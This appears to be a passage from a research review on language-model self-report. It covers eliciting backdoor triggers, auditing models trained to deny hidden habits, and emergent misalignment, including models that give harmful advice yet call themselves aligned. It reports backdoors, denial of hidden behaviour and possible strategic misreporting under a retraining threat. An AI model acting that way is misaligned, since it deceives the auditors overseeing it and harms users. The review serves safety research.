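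Naming the trigger is harder still, because training teaches the model to produce the behaviour when it sees the trigger, and the reversal curse means it often can't recall the trigger from the behaviour. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to a short program that prints "yes" if the user enters the right password and "no" otherwise, and that stores the password only in scrambled form. Anyone reading the program can see that it might print "yes", but can't tell which password is right.

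Their experiment fits the comparison, although they call the explanation partly speculative. They made thousands of fine-tuned versions of a model, each of which brought up a particular topic only when the prompt contained a code. They then trained one adapter across these versions to make them name their topics. On 100 new versions of the small model Qwen3-4B, the answers scored 4.76 out of 5 for similarity to the true topic, compared with 1.21 when the researchers asked without the adapter. When they trained an adapter to name the code instead, it failed in all 100 cases for each of the five models they tried.

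Shen and colleagues got models to name their backdoor triggers by rewarding guesses that brought out the bad behaviour. Betley's group had reportedly succeeded with larger models by adding training examples with the question and answer swapped, but Shen and colleagues found that this hardly helped two models with seven or eight billion weights. The best of 200 guesses scored at most 0.042, on a scale where 1 is an exact match. When they then rewarded successful guesses, scores rose to between 0.54 and 1.00 across five backdoors, and in four of the five the improvement came suddenly.

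The method only works if someone already knows what kind of bad behaviour to look for. It also relies on trial and error, so its success may come as much from search as from the model's self-knowledge. The coding model, for example, found many ordinary phrases that also made it write insecure code, though nobody had planted them. A developer would want to know about those phrases, but the model had not learned them as triggers.

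### Training models to report what they hide

Developers can also train a model to describe a hidden behaviour without asking it for the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues extended Goel's method to larger models and a wider range of habits. They tested their adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden bad habits and were further trained to deny them. An automated investigator identified the habit 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

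In a smaller model, even a single trained vector more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the models already contained the information and needed only a little help to report it, though they don't claim this is introspection in Binder's sense. The adapter's main weakness is false alarms. A model with none of the habits from the adapter's training tends to report some of them anyway.

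Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, measured how serious this is by testing Shenoy's adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven with a hidden behaviour and one without. In 59% of its answers, the adapter described a distinctive but incorrect habit. Their method, which trains a new adapter for each model from that model's fine-tuning data, reduced the figure to 29%. It gave at least one correct answer in five attempts on 66% of questions, compared with 39% for Shenoy's adapter. An auditor who doesn't know the truth would still have to work out which of the five answers to believe.

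Kutsyk and Zieliński's method computes a direction for the hidden behaviour and trains the adapter to keep that direction active while the model answers questions about itself. In effect, this supplies the common cause that is missing when the trigger is absent. The researchers need the fine-tuning data to find the direction, so the model's reports might only repeat the data. To check, they applied the method at several stages of training while a model learned to answer in French when it saw a trigger. While the behaviour was still weak, the method found it with at most 8% of questions. Once the model had learned the behaviour, the share rose to more than 50%, although the data was the same.

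Some reports also went beyond the training examples. One model, trained only on false answers to trivia questions, also gave false answers to other kinds of question. An automatic judge classed 420 of its 500 self-reports as correct, general descriptions, such as that it tends to say untrue things. But the judge was too generous, because independent raters agreed with only about 30% of the reports it had classed as general across the models in this part of the study.

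## Do models that training has made harmful say that they are harmful?

Emergent misalignment is harder to find than a taste for gambling, because the harm spreads to subjects that the training examples did not cover. Betley, Evans and six others reported the effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (February 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw, according to the OpenAI paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) write in *The Persona Selection Model* that models trained this way express desires to harm people or take over the world.

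*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) describes two comparisons that the group also ran. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The educational examples had the same answers as the original insecure-code examples, so the difference lay in what the request implied about whoever was answering. Secretly adding a security hole to a customer's program suggests bad intent in a way that writing one for a class does not. Evans's group later qualified this result in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), which found that GPT-4.1 trained on the educational examples does become misaligned when the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

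The effect also occurs with training data other than code. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced it by training models on wrong advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After GPT-4o was trained on bad car advice, its suggestions to a user who wanted to make money quickly included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Evans's group discovered the effect, but the detailed evidence on whether such models describe themselves as harmful comes from follow-up studies by other researchers.

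### Self-ratings that rise and fall with training

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) made GPT-4.1 harmful, asked it about itself, then trained the harm away and asked again. They trained one copy of each size of the model (full, mini and nano) on 800 trivia questions with wrong answers and another on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then realigned the copies by training them further on the same kind of material with correct answers or secure code. Including the three original models, this made 15 variants.

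To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each variant 320 prompts designed to provoke things like insults, stereotypes and dangerous advice. They sampled ten answers to each prompt, had GPT-4.1 score them, and counted only the most harmful one.

The self-ratings used six pairs of opposites, such as good and evil or honest and dishonest, and four formats. In the first, the model picked one of the two words. In the second, it gave a number from 0 to 10. In the third, it rated how well a statement such as "I am honest rather than dishonest" described it. In the fourth, which was indirect, the prompt gave a rule, such as that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful ones in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used to answer an unrelated question. They converted all the results to a scale from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned) and averaged them.

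Average self-rated harmfulness rose from 0.04 in the original models to 0.53 after the harmful training, then fell to 0.19 after realignment. Across the 15 variants, the rank correlation between self-rated and measured harmfulness was 0.79. This is partly because the three original models scored low on both measures. Without them, the published averages for the 12 fine-tuned variants give a correlation of about 0.66.

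An average near the middle of the scale is hard to interpret, because a model that answered at random would also score about 0.5. The trivia models averaged 0.67, and in hypothetical dilemmas they chose the misaligned option about 90% of the time, so they clearly described themselves as misaligned. The evidence from the code models is weaker, because they averaged 0.38 and often produced random or irrelevant output, such as more code. A model that answered half the questions at random and the rest as an ordinary assistant would score about 0.25, so random answers could explain much of the code models' rise in score.

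Fine-tuning can also change how a model uses a rating scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had models answer a questionnaire on moral attitudes while playing 100 different characters. GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after training on insecure code, and 48% after training on secure code. Vaugrante's study had no models trained only on harmless examples, so it can't separate the effect of harmful training from that of fine-tuning in general.

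In the smaller trivia models, self-ratings and behaviour came apart. The table gives measured harm and average self-rating, both from 0 to 1.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Harm after wrong answers | Harm after realignment | Self-rating after wrong answers | Self-rating after realignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.06 |
| Mini | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Nano | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.14 |

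The full model, trained on insecure code and then on secure code, recovered. Its self-rating fell to 0.14, and its harm score was only 0.17. The nano model also rated itself 0.14, close to the original nano model's 0.09, but its harm score stayed far above the original's 0.07. So models with the same self-rating can differ greatly in how harmful they are.

The models may have been right to lower their ratings of their own harmfulness. Realignment may have made them mostly safe, with harmful answers rarer but still frequent enough to turn up at least once in ten tries. Even so, a developer who relied on those ratings would release a model that still gives harmful answers to many prompts if users ask often enough.

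### Harmful models that identify as aligned

A second study, led by one of the same researchers, used a wider range of harmful training. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the open model Qwen 2.5 32B on six datasets. One contained insecure code, and the others contained bad advice on finance, medicine, extreme sports, law and security. The researchers then showed each copy descriptions of two AI systems and asked it to choose the one it more closely resembled in values, tendencies and typical behaviour. For example, one system was cautious and challenged stereotypes, while the other considered gender equality unnecessary.

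The finance, sports and medical models chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of runs. They had given harmful answers to between 87% and 93% of the test prompts, again counting the worst of ten tries. The insecure-code, security and legal models chose the aligned system every time, although they had given harmful answers to 65%, 97% and 92% of the prompts. Weckauff and colleagues call the first group "coherent-persona" models and the second "inverted-persona" models, where a persona is the consistent character that a model's answers express. Versions of Llama 3.1 70B trained on the same six datasets split the same way, though less sharply. The coherent-persona models chose the misaligned system 76% to 95% of the time, and the inverted-persona models 1% to 14%.

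The question was about typical behaviour, which the worst of ten answers doesn't represent. If each answer had the same chance of being harmful, one in ten would be enough to produce the insecure-code model's 65%. That model could have been right to call itself more like the cautious system. But the security and legal models gave harmful answers about as often as the coherent models, which chose the opposite description. So how often a model gave harmful answers can't have determined which description it chose.

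The researchers also showed each model one of its own answers next to an alternative written by the original Qwen, and asked which it would be more likely to give. The finance model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but no more often than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model picked its own answer 97% of the time when it was harmless and 14% of the time when it was very harmful. Each pair contained one harmful and one harmless answer, so the insecure-code model usually chose the harmless answer, whichever model had written it. The test measures what kind of answer a model attributes to itself more than whether it can recognise its own output.

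None of the six models was good at judging individual answers. When asked to predict the harm score a judge would give their answer, they guessed too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones. This remained true when they could see the answer, and the two groups did not differ notably.

### Self-ratings as an alarm

A developer who used the choice between two systems to detect harmful models would have caught three of the six harmful Qwen models. The developer would have missed the security model, which gave harmful answers to more of the prompts than any other model. Repeating the question would not have helped, because the three missed models chose the aligned system every time.

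The combined self-rating was more sensitive. On the pair "aligned" and "misaligned", the three inverted models scored between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code averaged 0.40 on the same pair, up from 0.05. Both studies found that training on insecure code raises a model's self-rating, even though the forced choice in the second study detected none of the harm. A developer who still had the original model could treat any clear rise as a warning and investigate. But this check would probably have missed the realigned nano model too.

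Whether a model's report about its own harmfulness looks accurate can also depend on how researchers measure harm. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes a model trained on insecure code that scored 0.00 on the eight questions researchers usually use to detect emergent misalignment, although its behaviour had shifted on a separate measure of discrimination. If that model gave itself a low rating for harmfulness, the rating would look accurate on the eight questions but inaccurate on the discrimination measure.

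Some harm appears only in particular contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% of them when the prompt also told it to format its answer as Python text. Training on harmless examples afterwards may only hide the problem. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 such examples removed the misalignment on their tests, but some of Dubiński's models still gave misaligned answers to prompts with coding cues after training on 10,000 harmless examples.

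Neither self-rating study included cues, such as a coding template, that might bring out harmful behaviour. A model that is harmful only in coding contexts might rate itself harmless in an ordinary conversation but harmful when the question comes in a coding template. Models have the same difficulty reporting backdoors. The lack of cues also makes the low self-ratings of the realigned GPT-4.1 models harder to interpret, because those models may have kept harmful behaviour that the plain questions did not bring out.

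### Is the model describing a character?

A model might rate itself as harmful without any knowledge of its own behaviour. Marks and colleagues propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its first stage of training, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, each fine-tuning example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Unrequested security flaws in the examples suggest that the Assistant is malicious, so the model's answers become more like a malicious character's on every subject. If asked whether it is harmful, that character may well say yes. This resembles the common-cause explanation of the lottery results, except that the common cause is a whole character rather than the concept of risk. Weckauff and colleagues point out that a model could answer in this way without any access to its internal states.

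There is good evidence that fine-tuning activates such characters. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found a direction in GPT-4o's activations that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this "toxic persona" direction made the ordinary model misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. They also trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for bad answers. Its reasoning then sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona, a kind of unprompted self-description. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models. When they searched a million web documents for text that activates the relevant features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

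Giordani argues instead that training on insecure code weakens the effects of the model's earlier safety training. In one example, a misaligned Qwen model assigned a harmful answer about the same probability as Qwen did before any assistant training. If this is right, a misaligned model may have stopped calling itself harmless without coming to see itself as harmful. That would fit the code models' middling self-ratings better than it would fit the trivia models' self-ratings.

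Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection. They think the close match between self-descriptions and measured behaviour, including the reversal after realignment, still suggests that the models have a consistent internal representation of how they behave. But the persona explanation also predicts the reversal, because training on correct answers would bring back the ordinary Assistant, which calls itself harmless. Cases where a model's behaviour and self-rating diverge could separate the two explanations. The realigned nano model rated itself like an ordinary assistant again while much of its harmful behaviour remained, which fits a change of character better than knowledge of its own behaviour.

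Neither explanation easily accounts for the inverted models, which behaved harmfully but identified as aligned. That self-description was inaccurate, and one would not expect it from an openly malicious character. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits that cause harmful answers without much affecting the traits that shape self-description. To look for signs of this, they found a direction for harmful behaviour by comparing the models' average activations during harmful and harmless answers. They found a direction for self-rated misalignment in the same way. The two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model.

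This is consistent with the earlier experiments on risk, in which researchers could change a model's self-description without changing its choices. But the directions were just as close to perpendicular in the coherent models, so this can't distinguish the two groups. Most self-ratings were single words or numbers, so the second direction may partly reflect which word the model was producing.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence that models' self-descriptions can change separately from their behaviour. Weckauff and colleagues trained models first on 600 examples in which the assistant claims to be conscious, and then on bad medical, sports or financial advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but the two groups were about equally harmful.

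Nobody yet knows which property of the training data produces an inverted model. Whether a model turns out coherent or inverted may depend more on how the examples were written than on the subject of the advice. All three datasets that produced coherent models come from one project, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, while the other three come from papers by Evans's group. Swapping the subjects, for example by writing legal advice in the first project's style, would help test this.

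A malicious character might also lie. The persona explanation could therefore account for both a harmful model that admits it is harmful and one that denies it, so the explanation is hard to refute unless it specifies the character in advance. Vaugrante and colleagues warn that a model capable of strategic deception might misreport its own misalignment, but neither study gave its models a reason to do so. Researchers could test this by telling a harmful model that it will be retrained if it rates itself as harmful, then comparing its answers with those it gives without that warning. The finance model would be a good one to start with because it identified so consistently as misaligned when its answers had no consequences.
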